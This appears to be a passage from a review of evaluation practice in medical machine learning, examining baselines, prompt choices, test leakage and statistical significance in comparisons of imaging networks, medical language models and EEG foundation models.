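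Some developers still avoid the strongest baseline or rely on datasets that separate methods poorly. *HybridMamba* (2025) reports the best average score on a 2023 edition of BraTS, 0.6 points ahead of the next network, but its six rivals include MedNeXt and not nnU-Net. *GMD-Mamba* (2026) also uses the 2023 edition but makes a more careful comparison, adopting the data split and training recipe of its strongest rival, SegMamba-V2. Its claim is also more modest, as SegMamba-V2 scored slightly higher on two of the three tumour regions but is seven times as large. *LightMIS* also emphasises size, coming within 0.15 points of nnU-Net on images of bowel polyps with less than 1% as many parameters. A smaller network can be valuable even when it is no more accurate.

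New architectures may also have an advantage on unfamiliar data. *U-Bench* (2025) compared 100 variants of the U-Net on 28 datasets. Few of the improvements over the U-Net were statistically significant when training and test data came from the same source, but significant improvements were much more common on datasets not used in training. Five-fold cross-validation within one dataset, as in the 2024 study, cannot reveal this advantage.

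The best current evidence for Transformers comes from the laboratory that had criticised them. Wald and colleagues designed PrimusV2, which has few convolutional parts and preserves finer detail than earlier Transformers. Its medium-sized version averaged 81.43 over nine datasets, compared with 80.73 for the original nnU-Net, 81.48 for ResEnc L and 81.72 for MedNeXt. Removing its Transformer blocks lowered its score on the development datasets by about five points, so the blocks contribute. Transformers trained from scratch can therefore match the best convolutional networks, but these results do not show that Transformers are better.

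Pretraining could still change that. A Transformer that learns by filling in hidden parts of a scan can skip those parts to reduce computation. In one example, hiding 80% of the scan instead of 50% cut a large Primus model's memory use by 40%, while ResEnc L's memory use stayed the same. A fair test would give both kinds of network the same pretraining scans and the same amount of computation.

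## Medical language models against the general models they were built from

Developers of imaging networks have often compared a new design with a poorly configured U-Net. Comparisons of language models have a similar weakness, because a model's score depends on how the question is presented, and authors can tune the presentation only for their own model.

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. Developers of medical language models usually take a finished general model and continue training it on medical text. *MedLLM* (2026), which introduces a very small medical model, gives two examples from 2023. PMC-LLaMA is the general model LLaMA trained further on 4.8 million research papers, and Meditron is a general model trained further on 48.1 billion tokens of articles, abstracts and clinical guidelines.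 Some developers also train on exam questions with answers, or on conversations.

The natural baseline for a claim that medical training helps is the base model, the general model from which the medical model was built. The two models share the same design, size and original training, so any difference in their scores should come from the extra medical training. With a different baseline, the difference could also come from size, design or original training data. The base model may already contain a good deal of medical knowledge, because the public text collections used to train general models often include articles from PubMed, the main source of training text for most medical models.

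### The prompt as a setting

A prompt is the text that a model receives. For a multiple-choice test, it contains an instruction, the question, the possible answers, and often a few similar questions with their correct answers, called worked examples.

Trivial details of the prompt can change the score. Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2025), in *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, searched for the best prompts for the medical model Clinical Camel and its base, Llama 2. On one set of clinical questions, the best prompts for the two models had the same instruction but different formatting. Clinical Camel's had double asterisks around the word "Question" and an equals sign after it, while Llama 2's had three hash signs before the word and a colon after it.

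Suppose a medical model scores 62% with prompt format P and 58% with format Q, while its base model scores 57% with P and 62% with Q. Authors who pick P because it suits their model, and use it for both, will report a lead of five points, and may believe the comparison is fair because both models got the same format. If each model gets its better format, both score 62%.

For the *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025), Google's developers found that a sentence such as "You are a helpful medical assistant" could improve general models' scores, so they added it to the prompts. But they ran MedGemma on medical tests at a temperature of zero, which makes a model always choose the most likely next token, and ran the other models at their default temperatures. The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) reports the same difference in temperature and says the developers chose zero after informal tests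 of their own model. It also says that changes to prompts sometimes had a significant effect on scores.

Better prompts can sometimes replace medical training. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* describes Medprompt, a method that picks worked examples to suit each question, has the model write out its reasoning, and combines its answers from several runs with the options shuffled. With this method, a general model could match or exceed specialised medical models on standard tests.

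### Twelve medical models and their bases

Jeong and colleagues compared twelve medical models with the general models they were built from. Ten were language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and two were vision-language models, which also read images. The researchers used eight sets of image questions and reported using 22 sets of text questions, although their tables list 21. Of the 21 listed, 13 test medical knowledge, mostly with exam-style questions. The other eight use clinical notes and ask, for example, whether a patient has diabetes or what an abbreviation stands for.

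For each model separately, the team tested all 110 combinations of 11 prompt formats and 10 sets of three worked examples on up to 500 validation questions, and kept the best. Where a medical model came with a recommended format, they varied only the examples. They then ran both models in each pair on the test questions and used the bootstrap, with 10,000 resamples, to find a 95% interval for the difference in accuracy. They counted a win or loss for the medical model only if the interval excluded zero, and a tie otherwise.

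| Questions | How the models were used | Comparisons | Won | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | No examples | 89 | 9.0% | 56.2% | 34.8% |
| Medical knowledge | Three examples | 89 | 12.4% | 49.4% | 38.2% |
| Medical knowledge | Fine-tuned | 26 | 53.8% | 46.2% | 0% |
| Clinical notes | No examples | 75 | 28.0% | 36.0% | 36.0% |
| Clinical notes | Three examples | 30 | 26.7% | 16.7% | 56.7% |
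| Clinical notes | Fine-tuned | 75 | 6.7% | 90.7% | 2.7% |
| Images | No examples | 16 | 6.3% | 75.0% | 18.8% |
| Images | Three examples | 16 | 6.3% | 81.3% | 12.5% |
| Images | Fine-tuned | 6 | 16.7% | 66.7% | 16.7% |

The most striking figure, the 56.7% loss rate on clinical notes, comes from only 30 comparisons, 17 of them losses. Full-length notes left no room for worked examples, so this test used three question sets.

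Without examples, Clinical Camel beat its base model, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, on seven of the eight note-based sets. Med42-v1, built from the same base, won on six, and neither lost on any. But Llama 2 had not been trained to follow instructions, so it may have failed to answer in a usable form. With three examples, Llama 2 beat Clinical Camel on two of three sets and tied on the third, though Med42-v1 still beat Llama 2 on two.

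Many of the medical models' losses also seem to come from the format of their answers. In the main analysis the models wrote freely, and an answer that matched several options counted as wrong. Jeong and colleagues repeated the test, forcing each model to pick one answer letter. On medical knowledge questions with three examples in the prompt, losses fell from 34 to 13 of 89, while wins hardly changed, from 11 to 10. The smaller Meditron model went from ten losses to none. The study is therefore better evidence that medical training brought no consistent gain than that it made the models worse at medicine.

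A tie also does not prove that two models are equally good, because nine of the thirteen knowledge sets have only 100 to 310 test questions. If two models disagree on 20 of 100 questions, one must be right on at least 15 of those 20, a lead of ten points, for the interval to exclude zero. On the largest set, which has 4,183 questions, a lead of 1.4 points would be enough at the same rate of disagreement.

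Medical training did help on exam-style questions after fine-tuning. For fine-tuning, the team trained both models further on each set's own training questions, trying 15 combinations of settings for each language model. On average, the medical models scored 1.6 points higher than their bases, and they were never significantly worse. This test left out the nine small sets, which may be one reason so many of the small gains were significant. On clinical notes, the medical models performed almost the same as their bases after fine-tuning.

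### One prompt for both models

Jeong and colleagues then repeated the comparison less carefully. They tuned the prompt for the medical model, gave the same prompt to its base model, and counted any higher accuracy as a win. The table shows how often the medical models won when the prompt included no worked examples.

| Questions | Separate prompts, with intervals | Medical model's prompt for both, without intervals |
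|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 9.0% | 74.2% |
| Clinical notes | 28.0% | 60.0% |
| Images | 6.3% | 62.5% |

The medical models' answers were the same in both columns. Only the base models' prompts and the rule for declaring a winner changed.

Raw accuracies are almost never equal, so under the new rule a medical model that is only as good as its general model would still win about half the time. The 62.5% on images is ten wins out of 16, and equally good models would do at least that well almost one time in four. The 74.2% on medical knowledge is 66 wins out of 89, which is too far above half for chance alone to explain.

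An earlier version of the study, *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Garg and colleagues, 2024), isolates the effect of the prompt by giving results and confidence intervals for each model with a shared prompt. On medical knowledge questions with three examples in the prompt, the medical models had 11 wins and 34 losses against their general counterparts when each model had its own prompt. When both models used the medical model's prompt, the medical models had 21 wins and 11 losses. Clinical Camel went from no wins and four losses to six wins and no losses.

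BioMistral changed in the opposite direction. It was the only medical model that won more often than it lost on knowledge questions both with and without examples. With three examples and separate prompts, it won on six of the 13 sets. When both models used BioMistral's prompt, they tied on all 13. The base model must therefore have scored higher on those six sets with BioMistral's prompt than with the prompt the team had selected for it. A likely reason is that the nine small sets had only 11 to 33 validation questions, too few to identify the best of 110 prompts reliably. Tuning prompts separately makes a comparison fairer, but a poorly chosen prompt can still put either model at a disadvantage.

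### What the original papers compared

The twelve models came from nine papers or releases. Jeong and colleagues checked whether each paper or release had compared its model with the base model, considered the effect of the prompt, and tested for statistical significance.

| Medical model | Compared with its base | Considered the prompt | Tested significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Med42-v2 | Yes | No | No |
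| Med42-v1 | Yes | No | No |
| OpenBioLLM | No | No | No |
| Clinical Camel | No | No | No |
| BioMistral | Yes | Partly | No |
| Meditron | Yes | Partly | No |
| BioMedGPT-LM | No | No | No |
| LLaVA-Med | Yes | No | No |
| Med-Flamingo | Yes | No | No |

Readers therefore could not tell what the medical training had added in three of the nine. Some comparisons with other models were also uneven. Meditron's developers fine-tuned their model on one exam collection and compared it with Clinical Camel, which was only prompted. Jeong and colleagues could not reliably reproduce Meditron's prompted scores with the published prompt format, so they searched for a better one.

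*BioMamba*, a later paper on a family of models trained further on PubMed abstracts, is more cautious about such comparisons. It describes its comparisons with other published biomedical models as "contextual rather than controlled".

### Exposure to test questions

Most medical exam collections are public, so a language model may have been trained on the test questions and their answers. Outsiders can rarely check for this form of leakage because many developers, including OpenBioLLM's, do not disclose their training text.

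Comparing a medical model with its base partly controls for exposure to test questions, since the medical model started from whatever the base had already learned. The medical training itself can still expose the model to them. Jeong and colleagues left the Med42 models out of the knowledge tests because Med42's developers had trained them on the same question collections. Exposure can also hide a real gain, because medical training has less room to improve the score if the base has already memorised many of the answers.

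Developers can also fit a model to a test without training on the test's questions. According to the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), the makers of a medical model called Cura 1T used feedback from two benchmarks to refine their training data and choose between versions. Cura 1T's high scores on those benchmarks are therefore weak evidence of how well it would do on new questions.

*LiveMedBench* (2026) is a benchmark designed to avoid testing models on material they saw in training. General models consistently outperformed medical ones on it. GPT-5.2 scored 39.2% and the larger MedGemma 5.9%, though Gemini 2.5 Flash, also a general model, scored only 6.4%. The comparison does not pair medical models with their base models, so it cannot show whether medical training helped.

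### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Jeong and colleagues tested medical models built on general models from 2023 and 2024, using only questions with fixed answers. They acknowledge that newer models, or tasks such as answering patients' questions in free text, might give a different result. Later studies have found clearer gains, but not in every case.

*CareMedEval dataset* (2025) tests whether models can critically assess research articles. It compares several medical models with their base models using a paired significance test. Only one pair, Qwen3-8B and its medical version II-Medical-8B, differed significantly. MedGemma and its base, Gemma 3, had similar scores.

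*Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 models on a much broader collection of benchmarks and gave each model a win rate based on how often it beat the others. The table shows the win rates on tasks with checkable answers.

| Medical model | Base model | Base's win rate | Medical model's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 4B | Gemma 3 4B | 0.321 | 0.378 |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | Gemma 3 4B | 0.321 | 0.376 |
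| MedGemma 27B | Gemma 3 27B | 0.461 | 0.502 |
| AntAngelMed | Ling Flash 2.0 | 0.517 | 0.552 |
| Baichuan-M2 | Qwen2.5 32B | 0.500 | 0.552 |
| Baichuan-M3 | Qwen3 235B | 0.603 | 0.598 |

The evidence is best for the three MedGemma models. Another table in the paper gives AntAngelMed 0.489 and its base 0.487, which would make its gain negligible. Baichuan-M2's lead may not come from medical training, because it was also trained to reason at length before answering and its base was not. Baichuan-M3 scored below its base here but above it on open-ended tasks, by 0.568 to 0.516.

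The models in this study shared the same prompts, which came from the original benchmarks where possible, so nobody had tuned the prompts for the medical models. The scoring program accepted an answer as a letter, as text or as both, because the team had noticed that medical models often ignored formatting instructions. This removes much of the earlier study's problem with answer formats. However, the paper's main comparison of medical and base models has no significance test.

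A medical model can outperform its base model and still score lower than another general model. In *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026), the smaller MedGemma and BioMed-R1-8B scored about 17% and 20% higher, in relative terms, than their respective base models. But Qwen3-8B, a general model with no medical tuning, had the highest average score.

The measure of quality matters as well. In *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) trained eight Qwen models further on German medical text and tested each at 18 points during training. Another language model judged whether the new answers were better than the original model's. The judge's preference for the new answers reached 90% of its final gain after a median of 1.7 billion tokens, compared with 3.5 billion for accuracy on multiple-choice questions. With only six models in the direct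 comparison, the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.06).

The early gains were mostly in clarity, helpfulness and engagement, while factual accuracy kept improving until the end. On 180 health conversations graded against physicians' criteria, only two of the eight medical models scored higher than the general models they were built from. A medical model can therefore score better with an automatic judge before its medical knowledge has improved much.

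### A large gain on health conversations

The largest recent gain over a base model comes from KMed-31B, which a team at the South Korean company NAVER built from Google's Gemma 4. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* compares the two models using the same tests and grader. These are the scores when both models reason before answering.

| Test | Type | Gemma 4 | KMed-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard | Conversations | 23.8 | 51.5 |
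| HealthBench Professional | Conversations | 42.0 | 59.2 |
| MedXpertQA Text | Multiple choice | 58.6 | 58.6 |
| JAMA Clinical Challenge | Multiple choice | 78.0 | 77.9 |
| NEJM AI QA | Multiple choice | 79.5 | 79.8 |
| MedQA | Multiple choice | 94.4 | 94.4 |

HealthBench Hard has 1,000 conversations, and the scores are averages over three runs, so chance cannot explain a gain of 28 points. The unchanged multiple-choice scores suggest that the model learned to respond better rather than to recall more medicine. They also fit Jeong and colleagues' finding that medical training does little to improve performance on exam questions.

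It is less certain how much better the responses are. A grading model checks each response against a list of criteria written by physicians. Longer responses tend to meet more criteria, and the scores are not adjusted for length. NAVER's team had also trained KMed-31B with rewards for meeting similar lists of criteria.

The prompt may matter too. When the team generated example responses for training, it used an instruction to look for missing information and check the user's assumptions. In the main comparison, each model received only the conversation, so Gemma 4 did not have this instruction. Testing Gemma 4 with the instruction would show how much of the gain a prompt could achieve without training.

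### Commercial models as baselines

Anyone who keeps a copy of an open base model can run it again years later, with new questions or a better prompt. A closed commercial model runs on its owner's computers, and the owner can change or withdraw it. After that, nobody can re-run the version that was tested, and later papers can only copy its score as a baseline. Authors can partly make up for this by recording the exact version, date and settings, and by publishing every answer. Later researchers could then re-score those answers and make paired comparisons, but they still could not test another prompt.

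A commercial model's name is not enough to identify the baseline, because its score can depend on whether it uses extended reasoning. In the *KMed-31B Technical Report*, GPT-5.6-sol scored 52.6 on MedXpertQA without extended reasoning and 59.5 with it. KMed-31B scored 58.6 with reasoning, so whether it outperforms GPT-5.6-sol depends on a setting that a results table could easily omit. The technical report avoids this problem by comparing models in the same mode.

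The same model's score can also vary. When Warner and colleagues shuffled the order of the answer options on a small benchmark, the accuracy of the commercial model Grok 4 varied by 0.11 between runs, compared with 0.02 when the order was fixed.

Commercial models also grade the responses, which makes copied scores even less reliable. The original HealthBench study used GPT-4.1 as the grader, whereas NAVER's team used GPT-5 mini and warns that its scores are not directly comparable with the published ones. The team's table of medical models still includes scores reported by other developers, which are clearly marked. One of these is another company's Baichuan-M4, which scored 49.7 on HealthBench Hard, compared with 51.5 for KMed-31B. A change of grader could easily account for the 1.8-point difference.

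## Brain-wave foundation models against hand-designed features

The obvious baseline for a medical language model is the general model it was built from. Brain-wave foundation models need two baselines: an untrained copy of the same network, to measure what pretraining added, and a simple classifier using hand-designed features, to test whether the task needed a large network at all.

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Neurologists search these recordings for the discharges that confirm epilepsy, and sleep technicians assign a sleep stage to each 30-second segment. *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) groups the hand-designed features used in such readings into six families, including the waves' shape, their complexity, their power at each frequency and the relations between channels.

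A typical hand-designed feature is relative band power, the share of the signal's total power that falls within a frequency band such as alpha (8 to 13 cycles per second). Researchers usually give such features to a simple classifier. *EEG-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of clinical tasks, uses two classifiers of this kind as baselines because they are easy to interpret and work well on small datasets.

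An EEG foundation model learns from thousands of hours of recordings without diagnoses, often by filling in hidden stretches of the signal. Researchers then use a smaller set of labelled recordings to adapt it to a task, hoping the pretraining will make up for the shortage of labels.

### The claims for BIOT and REVE

Yang, Westover and Sun (2023) compared their model, BIOT, with five other deep networks, which they ran themselves. One task was to detect seizures in CHB-MIT, a collection of recordings from children with epilepsy in Boston. The best of the other networks had a balanced accuracy of 0.639. BIOT scored 0.664 without pretraining and 0.707 after pretraining on six datasets. But the test used only four patients, two in each of two rounds, and the AUCs were much closer, at 0.866 for the best of the other networks and 0.876 for the pretrained BIOT.

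El Ouahidi, Lys and colleagues (2025) pretrained *REVE* on over 60,000 hours of recordings from about 25,000 people. They claimed state-of-the-art results on ten tasks and an average gain of 2.5 percentage points in balanced accuracy over CBraMod, the best earlier model. More than half of this gain came from one dataset of imagined movements, where REVE scored 64.0% and CBraMod 51.4%. REVE's average lead on the other eight datasets in the main table was 1.3 points.

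REVE's main comparison uses baseline scores copied from earlier papers. On TUAB, a collection of normal and abnormal recordings from Temple University Hospital, the scores of five rival networks match those in the BIOT paper to the fourth decimal. El Ouahidi and colleagues kept the earlier papers' data splits, which makes copying safer. On one sleep dataset, however, they found that the baseline code had used a chin electrode in place of an EEG electrode. They corrected this for REVE, so its scores on that dataset come from different inputs than the baselines' scores.

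All the baselines in both papers were neural networks, so neither paper showed that its model could beat hand-designed features.

### Four conditions, applied in order

Zare (2026), in *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks*, made that comparison for BIOT, REVE, CBraMod, LaBraM and EEGMamba. Zare froze each network and trained only a simple classifier on its outputs. The classifier was usually logistic regression, which had also been a strong baseline on hospital records.

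The hand-designed features came in two families, simple and enhanced. With 19 electrodes, the simple family had 173 features, mostly band powers and measures of the signal's size, speed and irregularity. The enhanced family had 291, including measures of how closely channels vary together.

Zare credits a lead to a foundation model only if it meets four conditions:

1. The model scores higher than the better of the two hand-designed families, with the same classifier and data split.
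2. The 95% interval for the difference, from a paired comparison, lies above zero.
3. The model's published list of pretraining data includes neither the test dataset nor a closely related source.
4. The pretrained model beats an untrained copy of itself, and its score with the true labels beats its scores with shuffled ones.

A claim that fails any one condition is rejected, regardless of the results of later checks. For example, a model may beat its untrained copy but still offer nothing that hand-designed features could not provide with less computation. Zare formulated the conditions only after running the analyses.

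The table gives AUCs for the best model without known exposure to the test data or a close relative of it.

| Task | Dataset | Size | Hand-designed features | Best eligible model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure or not | CHB-MIT | 23 patients | 0.715 | REVE, 0.793 | +0.078 |
| Alzheimer's or healthy | ds004504 | 65 people | 0.835 | BIOT, 0.836 | +0.001 |
| Alzheimer's or frontotemporal dementia | ds004504 | 59 people | 0.671 | REVE, 0.767 | +0.096 |
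| Awake or asleep | Sleep-EDF | 14 people | 0.686 | CBraMod, 0.683 | −0.003 |
| Healthy, mild impairment or dementia | CAUEEG | 1,187 recordings | 0.720 | BIOT, 0.677 | −0.043 |
| Normal or abnormal | TUAB | 253 people | 0.747 | None | Not comparable |

No task met all four conditions. On Sleep-EDF and CAUEEG, every tested model scored below the hand-designed features and failed the first condition. But the 0.003 gap on Sleep-EDF means little, because CBraMod's AUC had a standard deviation of 0.138 across the 14 people.

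The three positive differences did not meet the second condition. The interval for REVE's lead on Alzheimer's against frontotemporal dementia ran from −0.032 to 0.234, and the interval for BIOT's lead on Alzheimer's against healthy controls ran from −0.062 to 0.063. On that second task, REVE scored 0.828 and would have appeared to win if compared only with the simple features, which scored 0.806, but it scored lower than the enhanced features.

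On CHB-MIT, Zare also trained a gradient boosting model on the enhanced features, which raised their AUC to 0.739. This cut REVE's lead to 0.054, with an interval from −0.004 to 0.112.

### Exposure during pretraining

The comparison on TUAB was not fair. REVE had the highest AUC, 0.845, but Zare scored it on a sample of 3,000 four-second segments and the other methods on a different sample of 4,807. All five models had also trained on recordings from Temple University Hospital, which supplied 44% of REVE's pretraining data. El Ouahidi and colleagues had removed the test recordings from that data, but pretraining on other recordings of the hospital's patients, made with its equipment, may still have helped REVE.

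BIOT's exposure to CHB-MIT was more direct. It had the highest AUC on that dataset in Zare's study, 0.875, but the last stage of its pretraining had included the dataset's training patients and their seizure labels. Yang and colleagues used patients 1 to 19 for training, so BIOT had probably already learned from most of the 23 patients on whom Zare tested it. Zare's own split into training and test patients could not prevent this overlap.

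### Untrained copies and shuffled labels

An untrained copy of the foundation model has the same design but random weights instead of learned ones. It can still score well above chance because it turns each recording into many random combinations of the signal, and a classifier can pick out the useful ones.

| Task | Model | Pretrained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure or not | REVE | 0.793 | 0.691 |
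| Alzheimer's or frontotemporal dementia | REVE | 0.767 | 0.574 |
| Alzheimer's or frontotemporal dementia | BIOT | 0.687 | 0.633 |
| Alzheimer's or healthy | BIOT | 0.836 | 0.835 |
| Healthy, mild impairment or dementia | REVE | 0.570 | 0.667 |

On the seizure task, untrained REVE scored about as well as the simple hand-designed features (0.700), so pretraining seems to account for REVE's lead. Pretraining made almost no difference to how well BIOT separated Alzheimer's patients from healthy people.

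A separate problem is that a classifier with hundreds or thousands of inputs can find patterns in noise, and a faulty evaluation might count them as real performance. To check for this, Zare shuffled the labels 100 times and retrained the classifier each time. On the seizure task, the average AUC fell to 0.502 and no shuffle reached 0.793, which gives a p-value of 1/101, or about 0.01.

The result was less clear for REVE on the two dementias. When Zare averaged each person's segments before classification, REVE's AUC was 0.670. The p-value of 0.099 means nine of the 100 shuffles did at least as well. The 0.767 came from a different version, so this result doesn't directly test that score.

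Zare also adapted REVE on Western recordings, once with correct diagnoses and once with scrambled ones, and tested both versions on CAUEEG, a South Korean dataset. On a two-class task, their AUCs were 0.8397 and 0.8392, respectively. The correct diagnoses appear to have contributed nothing, but the two versions also had different training schedules, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels.

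### Signals in the wrong unit

CAUEEG looks like the best evidence against the foundation models, because it is large and the gaps are wide. When Zare chose the best of three classifiers for each method, the simple features scored 0.734 and the five models scored between 0.527 and 0.677. But REVE's pretraining appeared to make it worse than random numbers, which suggests something may have gone wrong with its input.

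One possible cause is the unit of measurement. Zare rescaled the signals in the other datasets but gave the frozen models CAUEEG's signals in volts. EEG signals typically measure tens of millionths of a volt, while El Ouahidi and colleagues had rescaled REVE's pretraining signals to a standard deviation of about one. REVE therefore apparently received signals tens of thousands of times weaker than those it was pretrained on. The unit did not affect the hand-designed features, because relative band power does not depend on it and Zare rescaled every feature before classification.

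The adapted versions of REVE received the signals in microvolts. On the three-way task, even the versions adapted with scrambled diagnoses averaged 0.704, compared with 0.570 for the frozen model. Other settings changed too, so this does not prove that the unit caused the difference. Until someone repeats the frozen test with rescaled signals, the CAUEEG results are weak evidence about what REVE can do. However, 0.704 is still below the 0.734 scored by the simple features.

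### Recognising the source dataset

Zare also tested whether a classifier could identify a recording's dataset from a model's outputs. For all five models, it separated CAUEEG from the dementia collection ds004504 with an AUC of 1.000. With shuffled dataset labels, the AUC fell to about 0.5.

This would be a serious problem in a study that took patients from one dataset and healthy controls from another. A model could then score perfectly without any information about disease, much as image file properties could separate the pooled pneumonia X-rays. Zare's diagnostic tasks avoid this problem because each uses a single dataset.

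The perfect score is not surprising, since the two datasets differ in equipment, patients and preparation, including the unit of the signal. But REVE's AUC was still 0.999 after Zare gave both datasets the same frequency range and scale. Zare did not report the same check for the hand-designed features, which might distinguish the datasets equally well.

### No advantage shown, or no advantage?

A model that fails Zare's second condition may still be better than the hand-designed features. The interval for REVE's lead on the two dementias implies a standard error of about 0.068. If REVE's true lead were 0.096, a study of 59 people would produce an interval entirely above zero only about 30% of the time. Raising that chance to 80% would take roughly 230 people.

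The evidence for REVE on seizures is stronger than the failed condition suggests. The two-sided p-value against gradient boosting was 0.088, which corresponds to about a 4% probability of a false claim, so REVE's lead would have passed the 5% limit that Christodoulou and colleagues applied to conference papers. Zare also picked gradient boosting after seeing results, which makes the comparison harder for REVE.

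Other choices may have hurt the foundation models or the hand-designed features. Seizures can produce unusually large waves, but Zare rescaled each four-second segment separately, which removed this clue for both REVE and the hand-designed features. REVE also received wrong electrode positions for most of the 18 channels. Zare rewrote part of EEGMamba to run on a laptop and did not check it against the original. Zare's main comparisons used frozen models, whereas the headline results for BIOT and REVE came from fine-tuning. Zare, the study's only author, declares a potential commercial interest in EEG-based biomarkers.

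Evidence that an advantage is absent, or too small to matter, requires a narrow interval around zero. Maye-Lasserre, Nguyen and Simidjievski (2026), in *Promises & Perils of EEG Foundation Models*, came closer to this by testing 23 versions of published models on 34 datasets. They compared each frozen model with an untrained copy, then repeated the comparison with hand-designed features added to both:

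gain from pretraining = score(pretrained) − score(untrained)

remaining gain = score(pretrained + features) − score(untrained + features)

Pretraining raised kappa, the measure of agreement from the Camelyon rebuilds, by an average of 0.070, with the largest gains in sleep staging (0.162) and clinical tasks (0.105). With the features added, the average gain fell to 0.002, and in all five main groups of tasks it was statistically equivalent to zero within a margin of 0.02. But REVE kept a gain of 0.066 on brain responses to events, and another model, LEAD, kept 0.058 on clinical tasks.

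To find out why so little remained, Maye-Lasserre and colleagues pretrained a small version of REVE on altered recordings. They scrambled the shape and timing of the waves but kept the power at each frequency and the relations between channels. On unaltered recordings, the model had an average kappa of 0.349, compared with 0.347 after pretraining on the originals and 0.146 without pretraining. Pretraining therefore seems to teach these models mainly what the hand-designed features already measure.

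EEG does, however, contain information that hand-designed features miss. EEGNet, a small network trained from scratch with labels, had a kappa of 0.41 on imagined movements, versus 0.10 for the frozen pretrained models.

### A benchmark that favours foundation models

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Benchmarking EEG Foundation Models at Scale*. They compared 30 foundation models with 25 baselines on 57 tasks, and excluded a model from the ranking wherever its pretraining data directly overlapped with the test dataset. The foundation models outperformed the baselines on most tasks, and REVE ranked first on recordings that measure each electrode separately instead of the difference between neighbouring ones.

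They also fine-tuned ten models and trained copies of them from scratch on the same labelled data. With all the labels, pretraining raised the average score by 8.2 points, and all ten models benefited. With only 2% of the labels, the average gain was 0.4 points. These results suggest that pretraining is useful, but they don't support the hope that it helps most when labels are scarce. Increasing the pretraining data from 600 to 30,000 hours raised the fine-tuned REVE's average score by 4.2 points on new people and 6.7 points on people already in the training data.

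Some of the benchmark team had also developed HEAR, one of the higher-ranked foundation models. A greater limitation is that 24 of the 25 baselines were deep networks, so the benchmark hardly tests whether hand-designed features would do as well. Chen et al. and Maye-Lasserre et al. both found that pretrained models usually beat untrained copies. Only Maye-Lasserre et al. gave both versions the hand-designed features, and most of the advantage then disappeared. Their main test used frozen models, so fine-tuned models might keep more of it.

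## What reviews and competitions show about the field

Researchers often re-run studies they already suspect, so re-running a few cannot show how common their faults are. Reviews cover many more papers, mostly by counting what each one reports. Competitions instead score every team's method on the same patients.

### How often authors share code and data

*Reproducibility in machine learning for health research* (McDermott, Wang and colleagues, 2021) examined 511 papers from machine learning conferences between 2017 and 2019. The table compares the health papers with those from two other fields.

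| Share of papers that | Health | Computer vision | Language processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released their code | 21% | 39% | 48% |
| Used public data | 55% | Over 90% | Over 90% |
| Used more than one dataset | 23% | 80% | 58% |
| Reported how much their results varied | 44% | 21% | 32% |

Health papers did worse on every measure except reporting variation. Privacy explains much of the gap in public data, but it does not explain the gap in code well, because code need not contain patient records. Few health papers used more than one dataset, which also weakens their outperformance claims, because a model that outperforms others at one hospital may not do so at another.

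Rates of code sharing and use of freely available data differ widely between reviews of single diseases. *Machine and Deep Learning for the Diagnosis, Prognosis, and Treatment of Cervical Cancer* (Vazquez, Rojas-García and colleagues, 2025) covered 153 studies published between January 2015 and April 2025. Only six (4%) shared their code, and 20 (13%) used freely available data.

Resen, Alzubaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Review of deep learning models for Alzheimer’s disease detection*, report a higher rate, but their figures don't match the 70 studies from 2010 to June 2025 that they say they included. They report that eight studies (27%) shared code or trained models, six (20%) offered them on request and 16 (53%) provided nothing. These counts add up to 30, and the percentages are correct only for that total. The figures probably describe the 30 studies that one of the review's tables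 lists in a qualitative synthesis, separately from 40 in a quantitative summary. If none of those 40 shared anything, the rate for all 70 would be 11%.

About 90% of the Alzheimer's studies used public brain scans, so most had no privacy reason to withhold their code. Only three studies supplied complete preprocessing scripts. Resen and colleagues cite evidence that small differences in preprocessing or in the cross-validation split can change accuracy by more than 5 to 10 points, several times the margin in most outperformance claims.

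### COVID-19 models from 2020

*Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate* (Roberts, Driggs and colleagues, 2020) searched for COVID-19 models based on chest X-rays or CT scans that appeared between 1 January and 3 October 2020. It found 319 relevant papers and reviewed in detail the 61 that were adequately documented (62 in the journal version). It concluded that none of the models was of potential clinical use.

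Of the 254 deep learning papers, 215 failed the documentation check, which used the essential items of CLAIM, a reporting checklist for medical imaging AI. Among those that failed, 58% did not describe image preprocessing well enough, and 61% did not adequately explain how the final model was chosen. Without that explanation, readers cannot rule out that a team picked the version with the best test score.

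Roberts and colleagues judged 54 of the 61 better-documented papers to be at high risk of bias in at least one respect. Some compared COVID-19 patients with a control group of children, so a network could score well by recognising children's chests. One paper described its test data as external, but that collection contained both of the datasets used for training. Only 13 of the 61 papers came with code, and seven of those included the trained network.

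The most successful network designs had reported accuracies of 0.88 to 0.99 on chest X-rays. Roberts and colleagues warn against comparing these figures directly, because the papers used different test data and different numbers of diagnoses. Because they assessed the papers without running the models, their verdict means that no paper gave good grounds for clinical use. Some of the models might still have worked. Researchers were also rushing in 2020, so these papers may be worse than usual.

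### Leakage across the sciences

Inflated scores also occur outside medicine. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) collected 22 earlier papers that found leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 studies in all. They regard 294 as a lower bound. This count does not show how common leakage is, because they gathered reports of errors instead of sampling studies at random.

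Kapoor and Narayanan sort leakage into eight types. One is preparing the training and test data together, as in the preterm birth studies that oversampled before splitting their data. Another is giving the model information it should not have, as in a study that used blood pressure medication as an input for predicting high blood pressure.

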